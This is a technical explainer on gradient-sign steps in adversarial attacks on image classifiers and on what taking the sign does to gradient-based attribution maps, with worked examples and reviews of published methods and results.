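Giving each feature its own cap, εᵢ, such as a tenth of its standard deviation, removes the dependence on units. The best step under these caps is εᵢ·sign(gᵢ), which is the same physical change whatever the units. But the choice of caps determines which changes in different features count as equal, and this would differ between caps based on standard deviation, full range and sensor precision.

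### Gradients too small to move a pixel

There is also a practical reason for taking the sign. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks* that raw gradients are extremely small, with a smallest unit of about 10⁻⁹, while digital images usually have only 8 bits per pixel. Adding the raw gradient to such an image would change nothing after rounding. Taking the sign lets the attacker change each pixel by the full amount the attack's limit allows in a single step. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues credit this reason to Goodfellow and colleagues, who mention the 8 bits only to justify the limit.

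Multiplying the gradient by a large constant mostly solves this problem, but the spread between large and small gradients remains. Suppose the cap is 16 brightness levels and the attacker scales the gradient so that the largest change is exactly 16. A pixel whose gradient is less than 1/32 of the largest then moves by less than half a level, and rounding to whole levels removes the change. A sign step would move the same pixel by 16 levels. This is an advantage of the sign for an attacker who has to save the result as an ordinary image file. It matters much less for attribution, which can keep the intermediate images as unrounded real numbers.

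Zhang and colleagues see the sign's disregard for differences in gradient size as a weakness. Their staircase method sorts the pixels into K groups by gradient size and moves the groups with larger gradients further. With two groups, the lower half moves 0.5 times the usual step and the upper half 1.5 times, so the average step stays the same. In the main experiments, they used 64 groups, a cap of 16 levels and 20 steps, and tried to make networks assign a chosen wrong class to 1,000 images. Overall, they report average improvements in transfer to other networks of 5.1% for normally trained models and 12.8% for models with adversarially trained defences. These improvements came with a method that partly restores the preference for large gradients, which the MFABA paper describes as a bias.

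### The factor between the loss and the probability

The sign also removes a difference between the gradient of the loss and the gradient of a class probability. If F is the probability of the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is L = −log F, and the chain rule gives

∂L/∂xᵢ = −(1/F)·∂F/∂xᵢ.

The factor 1/F is about 1.1 at F = 0.9 and 100 at F = 0.01. An attack using the raw loss gradient would therefore take much longer steps, relative to the probability gradient, once the model lost confidence in the correct class. Taking the sign removes this factor because it is positive and the same for every feature. The minus sign remains, since raising the loss lowers the probability.

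Dividing the gradient by its Euclidean length also cancels the factor, since the length contains 1/F too. The MFABA paper notes that the factor affects only the length of the gradient and treats MFABA's sharp and smooth versions as equivalent in this respect. The factor is thus a reason to normalise the step, but not to prefer the sign. Both methods cancel it only in the displacement. If the attribution multiplies the displacement by the gradient of the loss, 1/F reappears, and the scores add up to a change in loss. To explain a change in probability, the method has to multiply by the gradient of the probability instead.

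*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) contains an example of the same cancellation. The method learns attribution scores for parts of a language model by gradient descent, with a mask that keeps a fraction t of the parts. At the start of training, the gradient for each part is t(1 − t)·d, where d is that part's estimated effect relative to the average part. In its first update, the Adam optimiser divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's size plus a small constant. If the constant is small compared with the gradients, the factor t(1 − t) cancels and only the sign of d remains. If it is large, the update keeps the magnitudes, and the scores resemble those of Integrated Gradients.

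Taking signs before averaging can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose a part has an effect of +0.01 at 80% of the values of t and −1 at the other 20%. Its average effect is −0.192, but the average of the signs is +0.6. The paper therefore describes the sign-based scores as a different type of attribution. Dividing the whole gradient by its length would have removed the factor t(1 − t), which is the same for all parts at a given t, and kept the relative sizes of the effects.

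## How far the sign turns the gradient

A sign step points in a different direction from the gradient unless all the gradient's non-zero entries have the same size. The angle between them is larger when the gradient is spread more unevenly over the features, and it is typically about 50° in image classifiers. Several groups regard this turn as a flaw in sign-based attacks and have proposed steps that stay closer to the gradient's direction. The turn also matters for explanation, because the gradient of a linear classifier is perpendicular to its decision boundary and the sign vector usually isn't.

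### The angle and its range

The cosine of the angle θ between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their Euclidean lengths. The dot product of g and sign(g) is ‖g‖₁. If k entries of g are non-zero, the sign vector has k entries of size 1, so its length is √k. Therefore

cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√k · ‖g‖₂).

For the running example g = (0.9, −0.3, 0.3, 0.1), the cosine is 1.6 / (2 × 1) = 0.8, so the angle is 36.9°.

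The cosine is at most 1, and equals 1 only when all the non-zero entries have the same absolute value. The sign doesn't turn (0.5, −0.5, 0.5), for example, or any gradient with a single non-zero entry. If at least two entries are non-zero, ‖g‖₁ is larger than ‖g‖₂, so the cosine stays above 1/√k. The angle is always below 45° with two features, but it can come close to 89.9° with the 268,203 values of a 299 × 299 colour image. It can't reach 90°, because ‖g‖₁ is positive for any non-zero gradient. A small enough sign step therefore raises a smooth loss however far the sign turns the gradient.

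The formula has a simpler form. Let m be the mean size of the non-zero entries and s the standard deviation of those sizes. The mean of their squares is m² + s², so cos θ = m/√(m² + s²), which means that

tan θ = s/m.

The angle measures how much the magnitudes of the gradient's entries vary relative to their average. In the running example, m is 0.4 and s is 0.3, which again gives 36.9°. If many entries follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the cosine is about √(2/π), or 0.80, and the angle is about 37°. A Laplace distribution, which has more very small and very large values, gives about 0.71 and 45°.

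### Tiny gradients and exact zeros

Suppose a model has 10,000 features, of which 100 have a gradient of size 1 and the other 9,900 have a gradient of size 0.00001. The absolute values of the gradient sum to about 100.1, its Euclidean length is about 10, and the sign vector has a length of 100. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign vector is therefore 100.1 / (10 × 100), or about 0.1, which makes the angle about 84°.

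If the 9,900 tiny gradients are exactly zero instead, the sign vector has only 100 non-zero entries and a length of 10, so the cosine is 1 and the angle is 0°. The two versions of the gradient are only 0.001 apart in Euclidean distance, but the angle to the sign vector differs by 84° because the sign function jumps at zero. Since rounding errors can turn an exact zero into a tiny number, a measured angle may depend on the precision of the calculation.

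Moving the 9,900 features adds only about a thousandth to the attack's gain but makes the step ten times as long. The extra length doesn't count against a max-norm limit, but under a Euclidean limit it would use up most of the allowed change.

### Angles in image classifiers

Cheng and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradient and its sign during ten-step sign attacks on four ImageNet classifiers. The averages were between 0.59 and 0.63, or 51° to 54°. Zhang and colleagues found an average of 0.64, or 50°, for the first step on 1,000 images, using the combined gradient of three networks. The two teams share several members, so the measurements are not fully independent. Both results are well below the 0.80 expected if the gradient's values were normally distributed, so a minority of the pixel values accounts for much of the gradient's length.

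### Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods

Cheng and colleagues argue that the turn wastes part of each step. To a first approximation, a step δ raises the loss by

‖δ‖₂ · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between δ and g. A sign step with a cosine of 0.6 therefore gains only 60% as much as a gradient step of the same Euclidean length. In their two-dimensional example, where the gradient is (0.5, 0.1) and the angle 33.7°, the figure is 83%.

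The replacement has two versions. The fixed version scales the gradient to the length of the sign vector and clips the result at the max-norm cap. In the plain iterative attack, it raised the cosine to 0.98 or 0.99, and its perturbations were about 10% shorter than the sign attack's.

The adaptive version sets the scale by ranking the features from smallest gradient to largest. The feature at rank K moves by the usual step size, and all others move in proportion to their gradients. For attacks on normally trained networks, K was 120,000, so more than half of the 268,203 features moved further than in a sign step, unless the cap limited them.

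The experiments tested transfer, in which the attacker computes gradients on a source network and then tries the altered images on target networks whose gradients are unavailable. For attacks that aim at any wrong answer, the abstract reports that success rates on unseen networks rose by an average of 9.5 percentage points and a maximum of 27.5. The adaptive version produced the largest gain when combined with an attack that averages gradients over scaled copies of the image. With ResNet-152 as the source, it raised the success rate against Inception-ResNet v2 from 30.6% to 58.1%.

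A better direction accounts for only part of this improvement. In the plain iterative attack, the adaptive version's perturbations were 1.7 to 1.8 times as long as the sign version's, although both stayed within the same max-norm cap. Cheng and colleagues also chose K by its success against target networks that appear in their results, which may make the adaptive version look better than it is.

The fixed version is better evidence because it needs no such tuning and does not lengthen the perturbation. It improved the plain iterative attack by 9.8 points on average against normally trained networks. With momentum, the advantage of rescaling largely disappears, and even the adaptive version added only 3.3 points. Cheng and colleagues found that clipping affected 15% of the values at the tenth step with momentum and 0.8% without it.

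For attacks that aim at a chosen wrong class, the abstract reports gains of 12.7 points on average and 15.1 at most against defended models, but these figures match the results on the networks that supplied the gradients. On the networks held out from the attack, the adaptive version gained 8.3 points on average and 18.5 at most.

### Staircase steps and adaptive scaling

The staircase method of Zhang and colleagues, which moves groups of pixels with larger gradients further, raised the average cosine from 0.64 to 0.84. They did not aim for a cosine of 1, because the target network only resembles the source network, so following the source's gradient too closely can lead away from changes that fool both.

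Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack*, point out that a sign step can take only eight directions in a two-dimensional space. Instead of taking the sign, they multiply the gradient by a scaling factor, which is either fixed in advance or chosen for each image by a small network. They tuned the fixed factor on separate images. In one ImageNet comparison, the fixed factor raised attack success against eight unseen, normally trained networks by 1.5 to 4.2 points. The root-mean-square size of the perturbation fell by 13%, so a larger perturbation can't explain this improvement.

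The theoretical argument in the same paper is less convincing. It approximates taking the sign as multiplying the gradient by a large number, then shows that a smaller multiplier should transfer better. This compares two step lengths and leaves out the change of direction that the method is meant to correct.

### Why the sign step can still gain more

These attacks have a max-norm limit, and under that limit the sign step is the best one for a linear model, however large its angle to the gradient. The argument about wasted steps is instead based on comparing steps of equal Euclidean length.

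In the running example, a gradient step with the same Euclidean length as the sign step is (0.18, −0.06, 0.06, 0.02). Clipping each coordinate at the cap of 0.1 gives (0.1, −0.06, 0.06, 0.02).

| Step | Length | Cosine with g | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Clipped gradient step | 0.133 | 0.965 | 0.128 |

Since g has length 1, each step's gain is its length times the cosine of its angle with g. The clipped gradient step is better aligned with g, but clipping has shortened it by a third, which lowers the gain more than the better alignment raises it.

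On real networks, the gradient step can still raise the loss more than the sign step if the loss curves or if the attack stops before the features reach the cap. Transfer can also favour the gradient step, even when both models are linear. Suppose the target model has the gradient (0.8, 0.1, 0.2, −0.3). As in the source, x₁ is important, but the signs for x₂ and x₄ are the opposite of the source's. The sign step then gains 0.08 − 0.01 + 0.02 − 0.03 = 0.06 on the target, while the clipped gradient step gains 0.08 − 0.006 + 0.012 − 0.006 = 0.08. The gradient step does better because it moves less in the features where the source's sign was wrong. This only helps if small gradients are more likely than large ones to have the wrong sign for the target.

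### Tests from 2023 to 2026

If the advantage comes mainly from transfer, removing the sign should help little when the attacker has the target's own gradients. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, using seven-step attacks with ε = 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks. They tuned the step size separately for each method. The network's accuracy was 43.19% under ordinary PGD, which takes sign steps, and 44.54% under PGD with raw gradients, the weaker attack. By the last step, 86.9% of the values had reached the cap with the sign and 59.1% without it.

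Yang and colleagues attribute the weakness of the raw version partly to clipping after every step. If earlier gradients have pushed a feature far past the cap, clipping erases the excess, and a small gradient in the other direction then moves the feature back. Their alternative keeps an unclipped running total of the gradients and clips only the copy that the network receives as input. This lowered accuracy to 42.88%, slightly further than ordinary PGD. Across 19 combinations of network and limit, it lowered accuracy by 0 to 1.15 percentage points more than ordinary PGD, so using the sign weakens the attack very little in this setting.

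For transfer, the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) summarises the objection that the sign discards the gradient's amplitude and so may not produce the best adversarial examples. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests the alternatives more broadly, running many attacks under the same conditions, with ResNet-50 as the source and a cap of 16/255. Its published averages include ResNet-50 itself, on which nearly every iterative attack succeeds, so the last column averages over only the other twelve models and defences.

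| Attack | How it uses the gradient | Published average success, % | Without ResNet-50, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Repeated sign steps | 27.7 | 21.7 |
| Staircase | Sign steps, longer for larger gradients | 31.4 | 25.7 |
| MI-FGSM | Sign steps with momentum | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| AdaMSI-FGM | Momentum, with an adaptive step size instead of the sign | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| SMI-FGRM | Rescaled gradients from several nearby points | 53.9 | 50.1 |
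| EMI-FGSM | Sign steps, with gradients averaged over several points | 54.7 | 50.9 |
| MEF | Sign-based, seeking regions where the loss is flat | 77.5 | 75.7 |

In the closest comparisons, replacing the sign gives small gains. Staircase steps score about 4 points higher than plain sign steps, and replacing the sign in an attack with momentum adds about 2. SMI-FGRM, from *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023), scores much higher. It compresses the differences in gradient size with a logarithm and an S-shaped function, but it also combines gradients from several points around the image. EMI-FGSM also averages over several points but keeps the sign, and it does about as well, so SMI-FGRM's score does not show that rescaling is better than taking the sign.

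Wang, Ge and colleagues warn that many papers on transfer compare new attacks with weak baselines. They name AdaMSI-FGM among the later methods that fail to beat an older attack with variance tuning, which scored 52.7% in their test.

Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, attribute part of the problem to step length. They rewrite a sign step for feature i as a gradient step of size α/|gᵢ|. Near a maximum of the loss, gᵢ shrinks, so this step size grows and the input may overshoot the maximum and oscillate around it. In their experiment with ResNet-50 as the source and Inception v3 as the target, the success rate fell from 37.1% after two sign steps to 15.5% after twenty. Their remedy prevents each feature's step size from increasing. They prove that the version with momentum converges, assuming the loss is concave within the allowed region. Wang, Ge and colleagues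 instead attribute the poor transfer of repeated sign steps to overfitting to the source network, and both causes may contribute.

The angle between the gradient and its sign depends only on the gradient, so taking smaller steps does not reduce it. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) notes that an advantage derived for ordinary gradient steps therefore need not hold for sign steps, however small. The error from taking signs can shrink only in proportion to the step size, as the advantage does.

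For transfer, agreement between the signs of the source's and target's gradients may matter more than the angle between the source's gradient and its sign vector. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) measures this agreement as the cosine between the two networks' sign vectors. If no entry is zero, a cosine of 0.1 means 55% of the signs match.

The paper studies randomly resizing the image before computing the gradient, which helps some attacks and harms others. Resizing changed the agreement between source and target at the unaltered image too little to explain its effect on the success rate. When averaged over all the steps of the attack, though, agreement rose or fell with the success rate in all eight source-target pairs. Eight pairs are a small sample, but the result fits the linear example above, in which the sign step did worse because the signs of the two models' gradients differed.

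### The gradient and the decision boundary

The angle matters differently for an explanation, because no max-norm limit makes up for it. A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier's prediction changes. Suppose a linear classifier predicts "yes" when the running example f(x) is positive and "no" when it is negative. Any movement t along the boundary leaves f unchanged, so g·t = 0 and g is perpendicular to the boundary. One such movement is t = (1, 3, 0, 0), since 0.9 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0. Its dot product with the sign vector (1, −1, 1, 1) is −2, so the sign vector is not perpendicular to the boundary.

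Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, argue that only the normal vector, which is perpendicular to the decision boundary, faithfully explains a linear classifier's decision. Other vectors may also point in directions that raise the score, but they do not describe the boundary. The sign vector is one of these. The classifier 0.3x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.3x₄ has the same sign vector as the running example but a differently oriented boundary, so the sign vector alone is not enough to determine the boundary's orientation.

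Moving against the sign vector is a shortest route to the boundary under the max norm, which is useful to an attacker, while the gradient gives the boundary's orientation. Suppose f(x) is 0.4. The shortest route in Euclidean distance is to move 0.4 directly against the gradient, which changes x₁ by 0.36. Moving against the sign vector covers a Euclidean distance of 0.5 but changes no feature by more than 0.25. Perpendicularity also presupposes a common scale for the features, so recording one feature in different units changes the angle between g and sign(g).

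With more than two classes, the boundary between classes i and j lies where their scores are equal, so its normal is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. The gradient of one class's score alone may not be perpendicular to the boundary.

In a deep network, even the correct gradient may not describe the nearest boundary. A network with ReLU units divides the input space into regions. Within each region the network is linear, so its gradient is constant. The gradient is perpendicular to the nearest piece of the boundary if that piece lies in the same region as the input. Otherwise, the gradient may be perpendicular only to an extension of some other piece, which is not part of the actual boundary. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta interpret the advantage of iterative attacks over FGSM as an indication that this happens often.

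They also give a bound on the error. Let x′ be the nearest point on the boundary and n the normal there, with the length of the gradient at x′. If moving the input changes its gradient by at most λ times the distance moved, then

‖n − g(x)‖₂ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖₂.

The gradient thus approximates the normal well when the gradient changes slowly or the boundary is close. Taking the sign adds an error that does not shrink under these conditions. Even for an input on the boundary, where g equals n, the sign vector can be 50° from the normal.

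Wang, Fredrikson and Datta compute the gradient at x′ instead of at x to describe the boundary more accurately in ordinary networks. Their second method, Boundary-based Integrated Gradients, applies Integrated Gradients with x′ as the baseline, so it covers several nearby pieces of the boundary. Its scores also include each feature's displacement, so they need not form a normal vector either. Finding the exact x′ is computationally intractable for large networks, so Wang et al. run several attacks, including PGD, and keep the closest adversarial example. They use the attacks only to find this point, and compute the scores from gradients with their magnitudes intact.

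## What taking the sign does to an attribution map

Applying the sign function to a gradient gives every feature with a non-zero gradient a score of the same size, however small the gradient. The sign map still shows which way to move each feature to raise the output, but it no longer shows which features matter most. A one-step FGSM perturbation has the same problem when read as an explanation, because ε·sign(g) is a sign map multiplied by a constant.

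### The sign map in the running example

The table gives each feature's gradient, the gradient's sign, and the feature's share of each map's total in the running example, f(x) = 0.9x₁ − 0.3x₂ + 0.3x₃ + 0.1x₄. The shares are calculated from absolute values.

| Feature | Gradient | Share of the absolute gradient | Sign | Share of the sign map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 56.25% | 1 | 25% |
| x₂ | −0.3 | 18.75% | −1 | 25% |
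| x₃ | 0.3 | 18.75% | 1 | 25% |
| x₄ | 0.1 | 6.25% | 1 | 25% |

A change in x₁ affects the output nine times as much as an equal change in x₄, but both score 1 in the sign map, so their ranking is lost. The scores also lose any fixed relation to the output. Raising x₁ alone from 0 to 1 increases the output by 0.9, and raising x₄ alone from 0 to 1 increases it by 0.1, but multiplying the sign by the displacement gives 1 in both cases. No constant factor can correct this, since x₁ would need a factor of 0.9 and x₄ a factor of 0.1.

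The sign map preserves the direction of each effect. Raising x₁, x₃ or x₄ increases f, and so does lowering x₂. In a linear model this holds for changes of any size, but in a deep network it holds only near the input. The map is useful to someone who has already chosen a feature to change and only needs to know whether to raise or lower it.

Losing the ranking also makes insertion and deletion scores unreliable. Suppose all four features start at 1 and the deletion test sets them to 0 one at a time, recording f instead of a probability. Ranking by signed gradient gives the order x₁, x₃, x₄, x₂. The output goes from 1 to 0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and 0, and the area under the curve is 0.025. In the sign map, x₁, x₃ and x₄ are tied, so the software has to break the tie. If it removes x₄ first, then x₃ and x₁, the area is 0.425. The average over the six possible orders is 0.225. The same sign map can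 therefore score anywhere from 0.025 to 0.425, depending on a tie-breaking rule unrelated to the model.

When the map is an actual FGSM perturbation, its signs come from the gradient of the loss, so in a two-class model a positive entry marks a feature whose increase lowers the score of the correct class. Attack software also clips pixels to their valid range, so a black pixel that the attack would darken, or a white one it would brighten, stays the same even though its gradient is not zero.

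Clipping can even create a misleading picture. On an image of a white digit on a black background, the clipped perturbation can only brighten the background and darken the digit. The digit's outline may then be visible in the difference between the original and perturbed images, even if the signs of the gradient are random. An explanation should therefore use the gradient directly, or at least the perturbation before clipping.

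### Small gradients and numerical noise

The effect of small gradients is much larger in images, which have many more features. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose 1% of them, or 1,505, have a gradient of size 1 and the remaining 149,023 have a gradient of size 0.001. The absolute values add up to 1,505 + 149 = 1,654, so the relevant inputs hold 91% of the absolute map. In the sign map they hold only 1%. (The angle between the gradient and its sign is about 84° here.)

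Under a max-norm limit, an attacker can change the inputs with small gradients without having to change the others any less. In an attribution map, however, taking the sign gives these inputs scores as large as those of the relevant inputs, which are then hard to pick out because they are outnumbered a hundred to one.

If the small gradients are exactly zero, their signs are zero too, and the relevant inputs account for 100% of the sign map. An exact zero occurs, for example, when every path from an input to the output passes through an inactive ReLU unit. But backpropagation sums many products, and rounding can leave a tiny positive or negative number where the terms would cancel to zero in exact arithmetic.

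Suppose rounding turns the zeros in the example into values of size 10⁻⁹. Together they make up only about a ten-millionth of the absolute map's total magnitude, so the map looks the same as before. In the sign map, each of them becomes 1 or −1, so the relevant inputs' share drops from 100% to 1%. The signs of these values may also differ between computers that add the terms in different orders.

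A threshold can remove this noise by setting the score to zero wherever the gradient's magnitude is below τ. In the example, any τ between 0.001 and 1 separates the relevant inputs from the rest. Real gradients rarely have such a clear gap, so the choice of τ largely determines how much of the image the map marks. A threshold also makes the map depend on gradient magnitudes again, since they determine which signs are kept.

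*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* describes another way to reduce noise, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over copies of the input with added random noise. If we take the sign after averaging, any nonzero average, however small, becomes a score of 1 or −1. If we take the sign for each copy first, a feature's average score is the share of copies with a positive gradient minus the share with a negative one. A feature whose sign is random then scores close to zero, typically about 0.14 in size with 50 copies. But a feature with a steady gradient of 0.001 still scores 1, because this average measures how consistent the gradient's sign is, not how large the gradient is.

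### Sign maps of handwritten digits

A sign map can be an optimal attack and still be nearly useless as a picture of what the model has learned. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s and printed the weights next to their signs. The sign image is the best possible perturbation under a max-norm limit, yet they describe it as "not readily recognizable to a human observer" as having anything to do with 3s and 7s. Because the model is linear, error in the linear approximation can't explain this.

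Blank pixels may be part of the reason. In logistic regression, each training update to a weight is proportional to the value of its pixel. If a pixel near the edge is zero in every training image, its weight never changes unless training includes weight decay. A weight that starts at a small random value therefore keeps a random sign. This region looks nearly uniform grey in an image of the weights, but taking the signs turns it into a strong black-and-white pattern.

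Agarwal and colleagues made a similar comparison with ResNet-18, a deep network, on MNIST. They printed the gradients of several images above their signs. The gradients consist mainly of edges, and the digits 4 and 7 are recognisable in two of them. They found no such information in the signs, which they call "just a random noise".

The signs contain information about the model that a viewer can't see, even though they may look like noise. Large enough steps in the direction of the signs sharply lowered the same network's accuracy, which steps with random signs would be much less likely to do.

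Recognisable edges are also weak evidence that the gradient map explains the classification, because an edge detector would produce a recognisable 4 without any information about how the network classifies it. These comparisons show that taking the sign removes visible structure, but they don't establish that the structure was a correct explanation. They also rely on a few printed examples rather than a measurement over a whole dataset.

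### Absolute values and the sign of the input

Three operations on a gradient have similar names or formulas but produce different maps:

- **The sign of the gradient**, sign(gᵢ), keeps the direction of each effect and removes its size.
- **The absolute gradient**, |gᵢ|, keeps the size and removes the direction. Multiplying it by sign(gᵢ) gives back the original gradient.
- **The gradient times the sign of the input**, gᵢ·sign(xᵢ), keeps the size of the gradient. It reverses the gradient's sign where the input is negative and is zero where the input is zero.

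A related method, gradient times input, uses gᵢxᵢ. The table applies all four to the running example at the input (0.1, −2, 0, 3).

| Map | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the gradient | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Gradient × sign of the input | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Gradient × input | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.99 |

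Only the gradient times input scores add up to the output, which is 0.99 at this input and 0 when all features are 0. Replacing the input with its sign removes the effect of each feature's size, so x₁ moves from third place to first because its gradient is large even though its value is small. A positive score in this version means that moving the feature further from zero raises the output.

*SIGNed explanations*, a 2023 article by Gumpfer, Prim and colleagues, introduced a method called SIGN, short for "Sign-based Improvement of Gradient-based explaNations". The documentation of its software package, *Extended variant of ZeNNit with SIGNed explanations*, lists "Gradient × SIGN" next to "Gradient" and "Gradient × Input". This fits the third operation, which keeps the gradient's magnitude and multiplies the gradient by a sign instead of by the input. Despite its name, SIGN should not be confused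 with taking the sign of the gradient.

According to the package's description, SIGN is meant to reduce bias that several existing explanation methods introduce. Gradient times input, for example, is biased toward bright pixels. A dark pixel with a value of 0.01 and a gradient of 5 scores 0.05, while a white pixel with a value of 1 and a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.1. Multiplying the gradient by the sign of the input instead gives scores of 5 and 0.1. Whether the original scores are biased depends on what they are used to measure. They correctly estimate the effect of changing each pixel to black in a linear model, but they are a poor guide to how sensitive the model is to a dark pixel.

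The image tests of SIGN used two versions of the convolutional network VGG16, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Structural Changes in Myocardium* (Gumpfer, 2025) reports that SIGN outperformed leading explanation methods on image benchmarks. A later study applied it to electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and found that the explanations agreed with diagnostic patterns in medical guidelines. Such agreement makes an explanation easier for doctors to accept, but it is weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful to the network, which may rely on patterns the guidelines don't mention. These results support multiplying the gradient by the sign of the input, but they don't support discarding the gradient's magnitude.

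An appendix to *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* applies the paper's retraining test to the same product, gᵢ·sign(xᵢ), using the gradient of the predicted class's logit. For ordinary fully connected networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, ranking features by this product was no better than ranking them at random. For ordinary ResNet-18 models, it did better than ranking by absolute gradient when the test used less than half of the features. Absolute values may do worse because they rank strong evidence against a class as highly as strong evidence for it. For both types of network, ranking by the product worked better on adversarially trained models than on ordinary ones.

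The sign of the input also depends on preprocessing. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the map is the same as the plain gradient except at completely black pixels, because all other pixels are positive. If the software first subtracts the average brightness, darker-than-average pixels become negative and their scores change sign, even though the network's predictions can be identical in both versions.

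The gradient times the sign of the input also depends on units. In the earlier example, where the model's output rises by 2 per metre of height, this product is 2 if height is in metres and 0.02 if it is in centimetres. For a person 1.7 metres tall, the gradient times the input is 3.4 in either unit.

### AXAI and attacks that keep magnitudes

An attack's perturbation is more informative as an explanation if the attack moves features by different amounts. Rahnama and Tseng rely on this in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which introduces a method called AXAI. Their idea is that an attack changes the features that matter most to the prediction more strongly than the rest. AXAI turns these changes into an explanation in five steps:

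1. It attacks the image and subtracts the original, which gives the change to each pixel value.
2. It marks the values with the strongest changes, roughly those below the 15th or above the 85th percentile.
3. It divides the image into segments of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.
4. It calculates the density of each segment, the number of marked values divided by the segment's size.
5. It displays the K segments with the highest density, where the user chooses K.

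The first step uses PGD under a Euclidean limit, adding a multiple of the gradient itself, not its sign. If the total change exceeds this limit, the attack shrinks all of it by the same factor, which preserves the relative sizes. AXAI thus keeps the magnitudes until the second step, which reduces them to marked or unmarked. A value just beyond the threshold then counts as much as one far beyond it, and the final explanation shows where the attack was strong but not whether it increased or decreased the pixel values.

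AXAI would not work with a one-step sign attack. Every change would be ε or −ε, except where a pixel was clipped or its gradient was exactly zero. If both values were common, −ε would be the 15th percentile and ε the 85th, so the threshold would mark either every change or none. All segments would then have the same density.

If the attack keeps gradient magnitudes, AXAI can succeed even though it always marks about 30% of the values. In the image example, suppose the 1,505 relevant inputs fill one segment, while the small gradients vary slightly around 0.001 and are spread evenly over the rest of the image. If positive and negative gradients are equally common, a one-step gradient attack leads AXAI to mark about 45,158 values, including all those in the relevant segment and about 29% of those in each other segment. The relevant segment therefore has the highest density and ranks first. If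 the relevant inputs were instead scattered across many segments, they would barely change the densities.

Rahnama and Tseng chose the percentiles by attacking only part of each image. They started with the most strongly changed values and added more until the prediction changed, which took an average of about 15% at each end. They also tested attacks on only the outer 30% of the values or only the middle 70%. Attacking the outer values lowered accuracy to 16% for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and to 7% for ResNet-34 on ImageNet. Accuracy was 78% and 88% when they attacked only the middle values, and 92% and 80% when they attacked only the outermost 2%.

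This result is partly built into the attack. A gradient step changes each value in proportion to its gradient, so the value's contribution to the rise in loss is proportional to the square of the change. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the largest 30% by magnitude account for 78% of the rise. The measured distributions were close to normal but had more extreme values, which would raise this share. The test therefore confirms that the attack works mainly through its largest changes, but it isn't independent evidence that the network uses those features to classify the original image.

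Removing the segments is a more direct test. On ImageNet, blurring the five highest-ranked segments reduced ResNet-34's accuracy to 43%, while blurring the next five reduced it by 22%. The first figure is the remaining accuracy and the second is the size of a drop, so they can't be compared without the original accuracy. A comparison with five randomly chosen segments would also have helped, since blurring any part of an image can lower accuracy.

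The explanations also depend on which other classes the network can predict. In one example, an attack changed a prediction from "convertible" to "sports car", and AXAI highlighted the car's doors. Blurring the doors produced the same change. Rahnama and Tseng note that the two kinds of car have similar wheels but different doors. AXAI had therefore highlighted the feature that distinguishes a convertible from the closest competing class, which may not be the feature that distinguishes it from a horse.

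Repeating the attack step seems to add little. In an ImageNet example, Rahnama and Tseng's explanations looked the same whether they used a one-step Euclidean attack or PGD with different numbers of steps. Small differences between 10 and 40 steps appeared only when they used 50 times as many segments. If AXAI applied the percentiles directly to the gradient, it would mark the same values as it does after a one-step Euclidean attack, apart from the effects of clipping.

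## Attribution along a path of sign steps

A path attribution method can move the input by sign steps and still produce scores that reflect the gradient's magnitude, because it multiplies each movement by the gradient. After one step, a feature's score is proportional to its absolute gradient if the step is a sign step, and to its squared gradient if it is a normalised gradient step. Both rank the features in the same order, but the rankings can differ after several steps. In published tests of such methods, the scores have depended much less on the kind of step than on the choice of gradients.

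### Credit for one step

Suppose a method takes one step that raises f and then explains the rise in f. If g is the gradient at the starting point, feature i receives its gradient times its displacement:

- sign step: gᵢ · ε·sign(gᵢ) = ε|gᵢ|
- normalised gradient step: gᵢ · ε·gᵢ/‖g‖₂ = ε·gᵢ²/‖g‖₂

The table shows the result for the running example with ε = 0.1.

| Feature | Gradient | Credit, sign step | Share | Credit, normalised step | Share |
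|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 0.09 | 56.25% | 0.081 | 81% |
| x₂ | −0.3 | 0.03 | 18.75% | 0.009 | 9% |
| x₃ | 0.3 | 0.03 | 18.75% | 0.009 | 9% |
| x₄ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 6.25% | 0.001 | 1% |

The best step under a p-norm limit moves each feature in proportion to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)). Multiplying this step by the gradient raises the exponent by 1, so each feature's credit is proportional to |gᵢ|^q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The max norm gives q = 1 and the Euclidean norm gives q = 2. As p approaches 1, q grows without limit and the feature with the largest |gᵢ| receives all the credit.

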